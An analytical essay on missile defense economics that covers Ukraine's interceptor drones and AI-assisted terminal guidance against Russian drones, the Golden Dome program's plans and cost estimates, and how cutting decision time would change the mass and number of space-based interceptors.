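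The last seconds of an interception are the hardest, because the video reaches the pilot late and jamming can cut the radio link. Some newer interceptors carry a small computer that takes over then. *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone* (Zoria, 2026) describes one such model, Zirka, whose vision software finds the target, tracks it and steers, leaving the crew mostly to manage the closing speed. The operator still decides whether to lock on, the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal reported in July 2026. *ШI-перехоплення* ("AI interception"; Bogapov, 2026) describes a more automated system that had passed its first combat trials over the Kharkiv region by June. The system, built by a member of the Ukrainian government's defense technology program Brave1, reportedly automates 95 percent of the process from launch to impact.

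Cheap interceptor airframes and mass production probably explain most of Ukraine's improvement against ordinary Shaheds, because it came before software that helps the operator lock on was common. Ukraine stopped 80.2 percent of incoming drones in December 2025 and 90 percent in March 2026, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor drones flew nearly 55 percent more missions in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. In August, RBC-Ukraine still described the lock-on software as equipment that only some interceptors carried. The Defense Ministry also credited new air defense systems and improvements to older ones, so interceptor drones do not explain the whole rise.

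Replacing a $3.9 million Patriot missile with a $2,500 interceptor drone cuts the price of a shot by a factor of more than 1,500. If software then raised the success rate from two-thirds to 90 percent, the cost per kill would fall by only about another quarter.

Software should matter more against faster targets. Suppose an interceptor flies at 300 km/h and its camera picks up the target 500 meters away. If it chases an ordinary Shahed, which flies at about 185 km/h, the pilot has about 16 seconds to line up the hit. A jet drone flying at 400 km/h is too fast to chase, so the interceptor has to meet it head-on, and the pilot has less than three seconds. If the video arrives a fifth of a second late, the two drones are almost 40 meters closer than they appear to the pilot. Software running on the interceptor avoids this radio delay.

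Better software cannot make an interceptor faster, however, so Ukrainian companies also had to build new airframes to intercept jet drones. They are trying other weapons too. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) describes more than a dozen automated gun turrets near Kyiv that fire at jet drones on their final approach. No public figures separate the software's contribution to Ukraine's results against jet drones from that of the guns and faster interceptors.

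### The value of what the interceptor protects

Many air defense specialists think it is wrong to compare an interceptor's cost with the price of the attacker's weapon. Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defense officer, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the cost should be weighed against the loss the interceptor prevents. If a tenth of the missiles Iran fired in October 2024 had hit Israeli cities, 20 warheads of 750 kg each would have exploded there. Israel's Defense Ministry estimated that interceptions in June 2025 prevented about $15 billion in property damage, at least three times the cost of the American interceptors.

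CSIS had made a similar argument about the Red Sea, where the interceptors protected a route that carried about 10 percent of the world's seaborne trade in 2023. Cheaper weapons can also increase the risk to a ship. When the destroyer Gravely used its close-range gun instead of a missile, the incoming cruise missile got within a mile of the ship.

The argument is right about a single shot, but it depends on the defender having another interceptor for the next missile. When stocks are low, firing an interceptor now may leave none for a later, more dangerous missile. The real cost of the shot is then the damage the later missile does, which can be far more than $4 million. Israel already rationed its interceptors in October 2024, when, according to Mitchell, it let through some missiles that looked less destructive.

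The American interceptor shortage now affects decisions about war. It reportedly persuaded Trump to call off a major attack on Iran in July 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* (2026) reports that the Army's chief of staff had expected the shortage to last into 2030. More money cannot end it quickly, because new orders take about three years to begin arriving. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) write in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that American warships in the Red Sea "lost the exchange while winning every engagement." They support Golden Dome, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

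The defender can also save interceptors by destroying launchers. While US forces were striking thousands of targets in 2026, Iran's drone launches fell by 83 percent after the first week and its ballistic missile launches by 90 percent. The strikes probably explain much of the drop, though Iran may also have been saving missiles. The same approach worked less well in Yemen. During a nine-month deployment, one American carrier group used 135 Tomahawk cruise missiles, 420 air-to-surface weapons and 155 defensive Standard missiles, according to TWZ. The Houthis kept attacking ships after it left.

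Striking launchers before they fire saves interceptors, but between nuclear states it is the disarming attack that Russia and China fear, so it would undermine crisis stability.

### Russia's switch to jet drones

In 2026, Ukraine and Russia went through a short action-reaction cycle. Ukraine expanded its use of interceptor drones in early spring. Russia kept sending more drones, including about 2,500 in the week of May 11 to 17, and Ukraine kept shooting most of them down. Russian launches then declined.

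Russia turned to jet-powered versions of the Shahed, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. The share of drones that Ukraine stopped began to fall in June. Many of Ukraine's mobile gun crews were used to having about a minute to react. Against faster drones they may have as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*.

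By late September, the maker of the Sting S, an interceptor designed for jet drones, was preparing to mass-produce it. On September 30, Ukraine reported stopping 84 percent of jet drones, a record at the time (NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026)). Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) warned in October that problems with the Starlink satellite internet service threatened this progress.

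In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of Russia's jet drones and stopped 91 percent of its other drones, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. About 255 jet drones and about 70 others got through. These figures imply that Russia launched about 1,100 jet drones and roughly 800 others that week, so the jets had become the main threat. On December 6, Ukraine's commander-in-chief said its forces were shooting down 80 percent of jet drones but called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation" for air defense forces (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Russia plans to make up to 3,000 jet drones a month, according to UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026).

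Ukraine's interceptor drones are a good explanation for why Russia began using jet drones on a large scale in the summer of 2026. A jet drone costs more to build, and Russia had less reason to pay for it while ordinary Shaheds were getting through. The interceptors did not cause Russia to develop jet drones, since Iran had shown a jet-powered Shahed in 2023 and Russia had used a few before Ukraine had interceptor drones in large numbers. Russia was expanding its drone factories anyway, so Ukraine's defense explains the change in design better than the growth in the number of drones.

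Russia had already added decoy drones, commonly estimated to cost about $10,000 each, to its attacks. They are a serious problem for a defender who fires Patriots at them, but less so for one who spends $3,750 per kill, which is less than 40% of a decoy's estimated cost.

### What carries over to intercontinental missiles

Interceptor drones are cheap because a Shahed flies low and slowly enough for a small propeller aircraft to reach it. The same approach would not work against an ICBM warhead, which travels at about 7 km/s, more than 100 times as fast, and spends most of its flight in space, where propellers do not work. Reaching it there takes a large rocket and a kill vehicle with its own thrusters and sensors, which is why the newest US interceptors for ICBMs cost about $100 million each.

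The AI software used in Ukraine to steer interceptors in their last seconds would add little to defense against ICBMs. It replaces a human pilot on a vulnerable radio link, and ICBM interceptors already steer themselves to their targets without a pilot. In a 1984 US Army test, an interceptor hit a dummy warhead that it had found with its own infrared sensor.

Decoys are also much cheaper in space. A decoy drone needs wings, an engine and fuel to fly hundreds of kilometers through the air, and it costs perhaps a third as much as a real drone. A balloon released in space needs none of these to coast beside the warhead. If an interceptor costs tens of millions of dollars, the defender cannot shoot at everything the way Ukraine often can.

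Ukraine can also learn from its mistakes, since each engagement can help engineers improve the software. Its forces stopped more than 4,800 Shahed-type drones in October 2026, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). In the Red Sea, the US Navy cut the time needed to analyze an engagement from about 40 days to 48 hours and sent specialists to ships to correct software. A nuclear attack would leave far less time for such corrections, as Parnas pointed out about SDI.

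A defense that stops 90 percent of drones is a success when each one that gets through carries a conventional warhead weighing tens of kilograms, but the same rate would be far from enough against nuclear warheads.

The most relevant combat results come from the Middle East, where THAAD, SM-3 and Arrow hit ballistic missiles at a far higher rate than the Patriots of 1991 did, and some of these hits took place in space. Iran's missiles are slower than ICBMs, though, and the public record does not show how well the interceptors would cope with good decoys.

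Better tracking and assignment of interceptors could carry over to defense against ICBMs, since a defender with few interceptors gains from not firing a second at a target the first has destroyed. Stockpile limits also carry over, and they are more severe. The United States could move Patriots and THAADs between theaters during a war that lasted weeks, but it could not add to its 44 long-range interceptors during an ICBM flight of about 40 minutes.

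## Golden Dome's plan and cost, 2025–2026

On January 27, 2025, a week after returning to office, Trump signed an executive order, *The Iron Dome for America*, directing the Pentagon to plan a missile defense far larger than its 44 long-range interceptors. The order is the basis for the program he soon renamed Golden Dome.

### The order and the plan

Trump asked for a shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries," as quoted in TWZ's *Weaponizing Space Key To Trump's Iron Dome Missile Defense Shield Vision*. "Peer" and "near-peer" refer to Russia and China. Since 1991 the United States had planned its homeland missile defense only against limited strikes, and Trump dropped that limit. He also told the Pentagon to develop orbiting interceptors that could hit missiles during their boost phase, which the United States had last planned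 under Brilliant Pebbles.

The order also makes it US policy to guarantee the country's second-strike capability, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Iron Dome for America*. That is much easier than protecting the whole country, because enough US missiles can survive to retaliate even if many warheads get through.

In May 2025 Trump said Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, whom Trump chose to run the program, has since raised the figure to $185 billion, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026).

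The Pentagon kept Golden Dome's design secret until September 17, 2026, when Guetlein described two stages. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will finish the first stage by 2028, mainly by connecting weapons and sensors it already has. It is meant to stop an attack by a state such as North Korea, or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the leaders who would order retaliation. The second stage, due by 2035, would add lasers or other directed-energy weapons, new sensors and communications, and quantum technology.

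The 2028 stage is much narrower than Trump's order. The interceptors in Alaska and California have been assigned to defend against rogue states since 2004. Protecting leaders from a surprise attack is a newer goal, mainly concerning Russia and China, but it requires stopping only a few missiles. If the Pentagon does this by defending Washington, the result would resemble the single site the ABM Treaty allowed around a capital, which the Soviet Union built at Moscow.

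The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* (2026) argues that by 2028 the Pentagon can upgrade existing systems and demonstrate new technology but almost certainly cannot field a new strategic defense. Guetlein's 2028 stage mostly stays within those limits.

### Contracts, tests and money

By April 2026 the Space Force had awarded 20 contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to 12 companies to develop orbiting interceptors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The companies earn the money by passing four milestones. In August, Guetlein announced that all 12 had passed the first, a set of ground tests in which some had to move data from sensors to interceptors and others had to demonstrate propulsion.

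Flight tests begin in 2027. The Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that sends an interceptor to a chosen point in space, plus $40 million to the first team to do it. A team could pass this test without showing that it can hit a missile whose engines are still burning. Production contracts would follow only if Guetlein's office decides that a full constellation is feasible.

The budget is less settled than the schedule. In July 2025 Congress gave the program nearly $25 billion, including $5.6 billion for orbiting interceptors, through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for only $398 million through ordinary appropriations and $17.1 billion through a second reconciliation bill. In August 2026 Guetlein warned that "there is no Golden Dome" unless Congress makes its funding a priority (Novelly,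 2026, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). The next month John Thune, the Senate majority leader, indicated that another reconciliation bill was unlikely.

In November the senators who write the defense budget proposed adding $9.4 billion through the ordinary process and asked for an independent cost estimate within 90 days (DefenseScoop (2026), *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*). Congress had not passed their bill by early December. Marcia Holmes, the program's deputy director, said on November 16 that the delay did not worry the office because it had already committed all its money to contracts. A week later the White House asked for $5 billion in the next stopgap spending law, warning that the program would otherwise be "unable to continue production" (Smith (2026), *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden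 Dome in Next CR*). Both statements can be true, since money already under contract pays for current work but not for new work. The current stopgap law expires on December 11.

### What the $1.2 trillion would buy

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a defense matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion to develop, deploy and operate for 20 years. The Pentagon had not released its design, so CBO based the estimate on its own, which it describes in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026).

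The table shows where the money would go. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported CBO's figure for the orbiting interceptors, and Army Recognition's *U.S. Golden Dome Could Require 7800 Space Interceptors* (2026) reported CBO's figures for regional defenses and tracking satellites. The rows for new interceptor fields and SM-3 sites are CBO's costs per site multiplied by the number of sites. The per-site costs for long-range interceptor fields come from ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome*. The last row is the remainder.

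| Part of the system | What CBO assumed | Cost over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Orbiting interceptors | 7,800 satellites at a time | $743 billion |
| Regional defenses | 35 sectors with Patriot, THAAD, SM-6 and other interceptors | $187 billion |
| Tracking satellites | 135 | $90 billion |
| New long-range interceptor fields | 2, with 60 interceptors each | about $46 billion |
| SM-3 sites on land | 4, with 48 interceptors each | about $30 billion |
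| Everything else | Existing sites, research, communications, battle management | about $95 billion |

Even the regional defenses would strain American factories. At 32 THAAD interceptors and 84 Patriots per sector, 35 sectors would need 1,120 THAADs and 2,940 Patriots. Before the 2026 war with Iran, the United States had at most half that many THAAD interceptors, and fewer Patriots. Manufacturers will need until at least 2029 just to replace what US forces fired in that war.

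The 7,800 satellites would keep 20 interceptors within reach of a launch site, enough for two shots at each of ten ICBMs launched at almost the same time. Each available shot would therefore require 390 satellites. Each satellite costs $22 million and lasts about five years, so the United States would launch about 30,000 of them over 20 years. The first 7,800 would cost $172 billion. Replacing about 1,600 a year would cost about $35 billion annually, more than three times what the Missile Defense Agency now receives.

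Spending $743 billion to defend against a ten-missile raid comes to about $74 billion per missile. Moric and colleagues assume that an ICBM costs about $42 million, including its silo and upkeep. On that assumption, the defender would spend nearly 1,800 times as much as the attacker.

That ratio is an average, but Nitze's test concerns the cost of countering one more missile. If the attacker launched an eleventh missile from the same area at the same time, the defender would need two more interceptors within reach, and so 780 more in orbit. Keeping them there for 20 years would take about 3,000 satellites and $66 billion. The marginal cost is close to the average because most of the money goes to satellites, and the number needed grows in proportion to the size of the raid.

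The true figure could be lower because the program pays for development only once and satellites should get cheaper as factories make more of them. Launch location matters even more. If the eleventh missile came from another continent, the defender might need no new satellites, but a government trying to beat the defense would put that missile beside the others.

The defender would break even on that eleventh missile only if all 3,000 satellites cost no more than $42 million in total, or $14,000 each, including launch.

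### The Pentagon's $185 billion

Guetlein rejects the outside estimates. In April he told lawmakers that the estimators multiply the price of an older system, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Asked about CBO's figure, he said the office is "not estimating what I'm building." He expects to save money by using existing communications networks and, later, AI and directed energy.

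He is right that CBO priced a different system, but the Pentagon is largely responsible for the mismatch. David Mosher, who leads CBO's national security analysis, said in August that the Pentagon had refused CBO's requests for briefings. CBO suggests that the official plan may be smaller, or that other military accounts will pay for part of it. The $185 billion also covers about ten years, while CBO's estimate covers 20.

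The gap remains over the shorter period. Over ten years, CBO's orbiting layer would still need about 15,800 satellites, costing nearly $350 billion. The first 7,800 would use up 93 percent of the Pentagon's budget for the whole program. So the Pentagon either expects its interceptors to cost a small fraction of $22 million each or plans to buy far fewer than 7,800.

There is some evidence that interceptors could be cheaper. In 2025 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton proposed 2,000 of them for about $25 billion, or roughly $12 million each, including development. At CBO's ratio, though, only about five of the 2,000 satellites would be within reach of a launch site at any time, enough for two shots at each of two missiles. Wright also thinks that Booz Allen's interceptors, at 40 to 80 kg, are far too light. He estimates that the kill vehicle would weigh 95 kg with its fuel, not counting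 the rocket that carries it toward the missile.

Comparable American hardware is expensive too. A whole SM-3 Block IIA costs nearly $30 million, and the newest kill vehicles in Alaska cost about $60 million each in today's money. The Pentagon buys these in small numbers, so I expect a factory producing 1,600 satellites a year could probably charge much less for each one, but the Pentagon has published nothing that shows how much less.

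Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, estimates that Golden Dome could cost between $250 billion and $2.4 trillion. The range is wide mainly because nobody outside the program knows how many orbiting interceptors it will include. Harrison doubts that $185 billion could pay for a constellation large enough to matter. He expects the Pentagon either to leave the interceptors out of the final system or to stop at prototypes.

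In September 2026, the Foreign Policy Research Institute published a model by Stein and colleagues that tests the idea using much lower prices. They assume an interceptor costs $1.3 million, roughly what Brilliant Pebbles would cost today without program overhead, and call this a best case that is unlikely to come true. They size most of their constellations for one shot per missile, so a second shot would double the number of interceptors.

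Defending against four North Korean missiles would still take a constellation of more than 5,000 interceptors. This estimate assumes an interceptor speed of 4 km/s, 30 seconds to commit a shot, and a missile that burns out in 100 seconds, which North Korea may not be able to build yet. Defending against China's silo fields would take several thousand interceptors under the most favorable assumptions and tens of thousands under others.

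The cheapest case is a defense against Russia's Sarmat. A constellation that could take two shots at each of 34 missiles would cost about $4 billion to put in orbit. Stein and colleagues give its upkeep as $115 million a year, but their rule that a fifth of the satellites need replacing annually implies about $800 million. At that rate, the constellation would cost about $16 billion over 20 years, or $470 million per missile. A Sarmat surely costs more than an ordinary ICBM, but probably less than $470 million.

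The price is low because the model counts an intercept as successful even if it comes 100 seconds after the engines stop. By then the missile has released most of its warheads, so the defense could be counted as stopping every Sarmat while most of the warheads continued toward the United States.

In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller made a similar assumption when they argued that Brilliant Pebbles, a system of orbiting interceptors, would pass Nitze's test of being cost-effective at the margin against the SS-18. They allowed 600 seconds from launch until the missile had released its last warhead. Stein and colleagues used data from a satellite launcher built from SS-18 stages and found that the engines burn for only about 245 to 264 seconds.

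### What cheaper launch has changed

Cheaper launch is the biggest change in the defender's favor since SDI. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Defense News, 2025) reports that two studies, from 2004 and 2012, assumed launch to orbit cost $9,800 to $10,600 per pound. That is about $22,000 to $23,000 per kg, in line with typical prices since the 1970s. The studies estimated that constellations of 1,300 to 2,000 interceptors would cost $264 billion to $831 billion over 20 years, with launch accounting for 40 to 44 percent of the total.

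SpaceX now charges $74 million for a Falcon 9 launch, or about $4,200 per kg, although military customers have paid about 50 percent more. CBO assumed $500 per kg, which it thinks new heavy rockets such as SpaceX's Starship can achieve. At that price, launch makes up less than 5 percent of the cost of the orbiting layer, TWZ reports.

In its $743 billion estimate, CBO assumes a rocket much cheaper than those the Pentagon uses today, and launch accounts for at most $37 billion of the total. Launching the same satellites could cost up to about $310 billion on Falcon 9s at the commercial price, and up to about $1.7 trillion at the prices in the older studies. A constellation of this size is a serious proposal only because launch prices have fallen.

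But most of the possible saving from cheaper launch has already been made. Free launch would cut CBO's estimate by less than 5 percent, because the remaining cost is the satellites themselves. Cheaper rockets also don't keep a satellite over the missile launch site. Even at $500 per kg, the break-even price of $14,000 would pay to launch only 28 kg, less than the lightest estimate for a complete Brilliant Pebble, and would leave nothing to pay for the satellite.

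Much cheaper launch could still help indirectly by making heavy, fast interceptors more attractive. Faster interceptors can reach a missile from farther away, so the defender needs fewer of them, but they need much heavier rockets. In Stein and colleagues' model, the 8 km/s constellation has the fewest satellites but costs the most at Falcon 9 prices. Weight also limits how fast interceptors can be, since Wright estimates that one reaching 9.9 km/s would weigh nearly 20 tons, more than a reusable Falcon 9 normally carries.

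### Judging the plan by Nitze's criteria

Nitze required a defense to be effective, survivable and cost-effective at the margin. The Pentagon has published too little to judge Golden Dome's effectiveness. Holmes says that its command and control software "passed with flying colors" in several tests, but the program has released few details. No company will test an interceptor in flight under the program before 2027, so the interceptors' kill probability is unknown. If it were 0.5, two shots at each of ten missiles would let 2.5 through on average. If it were 0.8, they would let 0.4 through. The ground-based layers would have to deal with the warheads and decoys those missiles released.

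CBO's system is meant for attacks of about that size. It could engage everything a regional adversary fired, but a full Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it. Even the $1.2 trillion version therefore fails the first test by the standard of Trump's order, though a much smaller system might pass by the standard Guetlein set for 2028.

The satellites are vulnerable because they follow predictable paths and pass over hostile territory about every 90 minutes. A 1990 Lawrence Livermore study, which Stein and colleagues cite, found that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Brilliant Pebbles. Today's anti-satellite missiles probably cost much more than the ones in that study.

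An attacker could open a gap in the constellation of 7,800 satellites by destroying only the 20 or so within reach of its launch site. The gap would last a few minutes, about as long as a missile's engines burn. If each anti-satellite weapon cost as much as an ICBM, 20 of them would cost $840 million, or about half a percent of the price of the first 7,800 satellites. The attack would give warning, and the satellites might maneuver or shoot back, but CBO's estimate does not include the cost of those defenses.

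On CBO's figures, orbiting interceptors would cost the defender more than 1,000 times what the attacker spends. The ratio is much lower for ground-based interceptors. A field of 60 would cost about $23 billion over 20 years, or $390 million per interceptor. If the defender fired four at each warhead and the attacker used no decoys, the defender would spend about 37 times the price of a single-warhead missile. Counting only the $111 million purchase price of a new interceptor lowers the ratio to about 11.

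The difference matters most against North Korea. If it added ten single-warhead missiles for $420 million, the United States would have to spend about $660 billion over 20 years to match them from orbit, which is unrealistic even for a rich country. Matching them from the ground would take 40 more interceptors, costing $4 billion to $16 billion. The United States could afford that and might well outlast a much poorer opponent, provided that the new missiles did not also release decoys that U.S. radars mistook for warheads.

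## What faster decisions gain against a boosting missile

If software shortened the wait before firing, each orbiting interceptor could cover a larger area and reach more missiles before they release decoys. This is the strongest argument for AI in space-based defense, and Wright provides equations to test it.

### The first 45 seconds

Wright considers a solid-fuel missile with a range of 10,000 km that burns for 180 seconds. Clouds can hide the plume until the missile reaches an altitude of about 7 km, so early-warning satellites cannot reliably detect it until about 30 seconds after launch. The defense then needs roughly 15 seconds of tracking to predict where an interceptor could meet the missile, so it cannot usefully fire until about 45 seconds after launch.

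The interceptor also has to hit at least 5 seconds before burnout. A missile whose engines stop 4 seconds early could still fly 8,000 km, far enough to reach the northwestern United States from North Korea. To protect Alaska as well, the interceptor would have to hit about 12 seconds before burnout.

An interceptor fired 45 seconds after the missile's launch has at most 130 seconds to reach it. If commanders take 30 seconds to decide, the interceptor fires at 75 seconds and has at most 100 seconds.

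### From seconds to kilograms

In one of Wright's layouts, 2,000 satellites are evenly spaced in 20 near-polar orbits at an altitude of 300 km. To leave no gaps north of 25 degrees latitude, an area that includes nearly all of Iran and China, each interceptor has to cover a circle about 500 km in radius. The missile's engines stop about 100 km below the satellites, so an interceptor has to travel at most about 510 km.

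Covering 510 km in 100 seconds takes an average speed of 5.1 km/s. The interceptor accelerates at 15 times Earth's gravity and needs about 45 seconds to reach full speed, so its final speed must be 6.6 km/s. With 130 seconds, the required average falls to 3.9 km/s and the final speed to 4.4 km/s.

A rocket has to carry the fuel it will burn later, so extra speed multiplies its weight. The rocket equation gives the ratio of a rocket's mass before and after it burns its fuel:

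m_start / m_end = e^(Δv / v_e)

Here Δv is the change in speed and v_e is the speed of the exhaust, which Wright takes as 2.75 km/s for the interceptor's booster. The ratio is about 5 at 4.4 km/s and about 11 at 6.6 km/s. Fuel tanks add weight of their own, and splitting the booster into two stages saves some by dropping the first tank early. With both effects included, the formula is:

interceptor mass = 95 kg / [1.1 · e^(−Δv / 5.5) − 0.1]²

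The 95 kg is the kill vehicle with its steering fuel, and Δv is in km/s. The interceptor has a mass of 610 kg at the lower speed and 1,775 kg at the higher one. Wright adds 40 percent for the part of the satellite that stays in orbit, bringing the totals to 855 kg and 2,490 kg.

Wright calculated the table's rows for 0 and 30 seconds of decision time. The other rows use the same equations and the same 2,000 satellites. The launch costs are based on CBO's figure of $500 per kg and the Falcon 9 price of $4,200 per kg.

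| Time to decide | Interceptor fires at | Speed needed | Satellite mass | Launching 2,000 at $500 per kg | Launching 2,000 at $4,200 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 75 s | 6.6 km/s | 2,490 kg | $2.5 billion | $20.9 billion |
| 20 seconds | 65 s | 5.6 km/s | 1,510 kg | $1.5 billion | $12.7 billion |
| 10 seconds | 55 s | 4.9 km/s | 1,100 kg | $1.1 billion | $9.2 billion |
| None | 45 s | 4.4 km/s | 855 kg | $0.9 billion | $7.2 billion |
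| None, and tracking takes 5 seconds instead of 15 | 35 s | 4.0 km/s | 730 kg | $0.7 billion | $6.1 billion |

Cutting decision time from 30 seconds to 20 saves nearly a ton per satellite. Cutting it from 10 seconds to zero saves about 245 kg, and cutting another 10 seconds from tracking time saves only about 125 kg. Most of the benefit therefore comes from speeding up an ordinary decision rather than from firing at the earliest possible instant.

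Eliminating the decision time would save nearly $14 billion in launch costs on each set of satellites at Falcon 9 prices, or $1.6 billion at $500 per kg. If each rocket carries 17.5 tons, it would also cut the number of launches from about 285 to about 100. At CBO's figure of $22 million per satellite, 2,000 satellites would cost $44 billion, excluding launch. Lighter satellites would probably also cost less to build, but most of the weight saved is in the booster rather than in sensors and electronics.

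### Fewer satellites instead of lighter ones

A defender could also use the extra seconds to buy fewer satellites. *Alternatives for Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (Arthur and Samanta Roy, 2004), a CBO study, explains that designers can make up for a slow decision with faster interceptors, or the reverse, and that the cheapest mix depends on launch prices. Launch now costs much less than the satellites do, so reducing the number of satellites saves more than reducing their weight.

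The American Physical Society panel estimated how many satellites it would take to defend against North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds. With interceptors that reach 4 km/s, keeping at least one within reach of a single missile would take about 3,600 satellites if commanders have 30 seconds to decide and about 1,600 if they have no decision time. For ten missiles launched together, the numbers are 36,000 and 16,000. At $22 million per satellite, removing the 30 seconds in the ten-missile case would save $440 billion.

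The gain is much smaller against slow-burning missiles. The liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, and by the panel's figures, defending against a single one takes 500 satellites with 30 seconds to decide and 400 with none. North Korea has both liquid- and solid-fuel missiles, so the value of a faster decision will grow as it moves to solid fuel.

CBO's estimate for Golden Dome may already include most of this gain. Its 7,800 satellites could take two shots at each of ten missiles, while the panel estimated 16,000 satellites for one shot each. Stein and colleagues could not find a firing time in CBO's report, but their modeling suggests it assumed about 15 seconds after launch, which is before Wright thinks satellites can detect the missile. If they are right, AI that only removed the decision time would not reduce the $1.2 trillion estimate, and a realistic firing time would raise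 it.

### Can software beat 45 seconds?

Software cannot speed up the first 30 seconds, because it has no data until a sensor detects the plume. More sensitive satellites might detect it sooner. In 2003 Gregory Canavan, who had helped make the case for Brilliant Pebbles, argued that the next generation of infrared satellites could allow an interceptor to be fired 30 seconds after the missile's launch.

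The 15 seconds of tracking are a better target for AI. Several satellites viewing the missile from different angles would give software more data to estimate its speed and direction. Booz Allen Hamilton appeared to claim that "advanced tracking" with AI would let its proposed interceptors fire very early, but it did not provide more details when Wright asked. General Guetlein has called command and control Golden Dome's "secret sauce," also without giving details. The American Physical Society panel says better sensors and machine learning might add time, but it calls the improvements "as-yet-unquantified."

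A harder limit is that the missile has barely started on its course. Between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, it travels less than 10 km in altitude and range. An attacker can also program it to set off in one direction and turn later, for example toward Alaska instead of New England. Software trained on earlier test flights could guess the likely path from the launch site and the first few seconds of data, but sensors cannot detect a turn before the missile makes it.

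An interceptor fired on a poor guess needs more fuel to correct its course later. Wright's kill vehicle weighs 30 kg without fuel and tanks, and 95 kg with enough of both for the 2.5 km/s of steering it needs. The booster formula then multiplies any added weight. By those equations, firing at 35 seconds instead of 45 would cut the satellite from 855 kg to 730 kg, but an extra 0.3 km/s of steering would cancel that reduction. According to the American Physical Society panel, a 2012 National Academies study found that firing earlier than about 45 seconds against a solid-fuel missile would be counterproductive.

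The gain from automating the decision is more robust, because cutting the time from 75 seconds to 45 would save weight unless it required about 1.6 km/s of extra steering.

### What the 30 seconds are for

Commanders spend part of the decision time waiting for the missile's path and type to become clearer. By 75 seconds it has traveled about 70 km, which narrows down where an interceptor could meet it. Its first stage has also burned out, which confirms whether it uses solid or liquid fuel and makes the rest of its boost easier to predict.

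Waiting to fire also helps avoid mistakes. Stein and colleagues warn that a system firing 15 seconds after launch could attack a peaceful space launch or a sounding rocket, a small rocket that carries scientific instruments. If few interceptors are in range, firing one at the wrong rocket might leave none for a real missile. AI can shorten the time people need to check the data, but it cannot provide data that the missile has not yet produced.

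The choice also gets built into the hardware. The 855 kg satellites cover their area only if they fire at 45 seconds. If the United States launched them and a president later wanted 30 seconds to decide, each interceptor's radius would shrink from 500 km to about 360 km, and the constellation would have gaps that an attacker could calculate in advance. If it launched the 2,490 kg satellites and later installed faster software, each interceptor's radius would grow to about 700 km and its area would nearly double. Heavy satellites with better software would be the safer purchase, since commanders could still choose to wait.

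Faster software cannot close the coverage gaps left by Booz Allen's very light satellites. Wright calculated coverage for 240 kg satellites, three times the weight of the heaviest that the company proposed. Even with no decision time, 2,000 of them would cover only 23 percent of the sky at 45 degrees latitude. Closing the gaps would take about 14,000 satellites.

### Salvos and decoy boosters

In Wright's layout of 2,000 evenly spaced satellites, only one interceptor could reach a missile in the areas where the circles do not overlap. If two missiles were launched together from such an area, at least one would get past the defense, however quickly the computers worked. *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (Scoles, 2026) quotes Todd Harrison's estimate that about 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth. But an attacker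 who can track the satellites could launch when the fewest are overhead.

Booz Allen's original plan put the satellites in groups of five to deal with salvos. With the same 2,000 satellites, the groups would be so far apart that each interceptor would have to cover a radius of 950 km, but an interceptor that accelerated at 15 times Earth's gravity for the full 100 seconds would travel only 735 km. Placing five interceptors at every point in the evenly spaced layout would solve that problem but take 10,000 satellites.

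Removing the decision time helps against salvos. The American Physical Society panel's figures imply that 36,000 satellites could engage ten Hwasong-18s if commanders have 30 seconds to decide, and about 22 if the decision takes no time. To offset that gain, the attacker would need about a dozen more missiles. These would cost about $240 million in total, using the panel's estimate of about $20 million per additional missile, which is based on the US Minuteman III. The attacker would have to launch all its missiles within about 200 seconds, because new satellites move into range after that.

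Stein and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit the gap a salvo leaves. The attacker would first launch missiles from silos to use up the interceptors overhead, then fire through the gap from mobile launchers farther along the satellites' path. They note that a constellation with orbits on many tracks could guard against this tactic.

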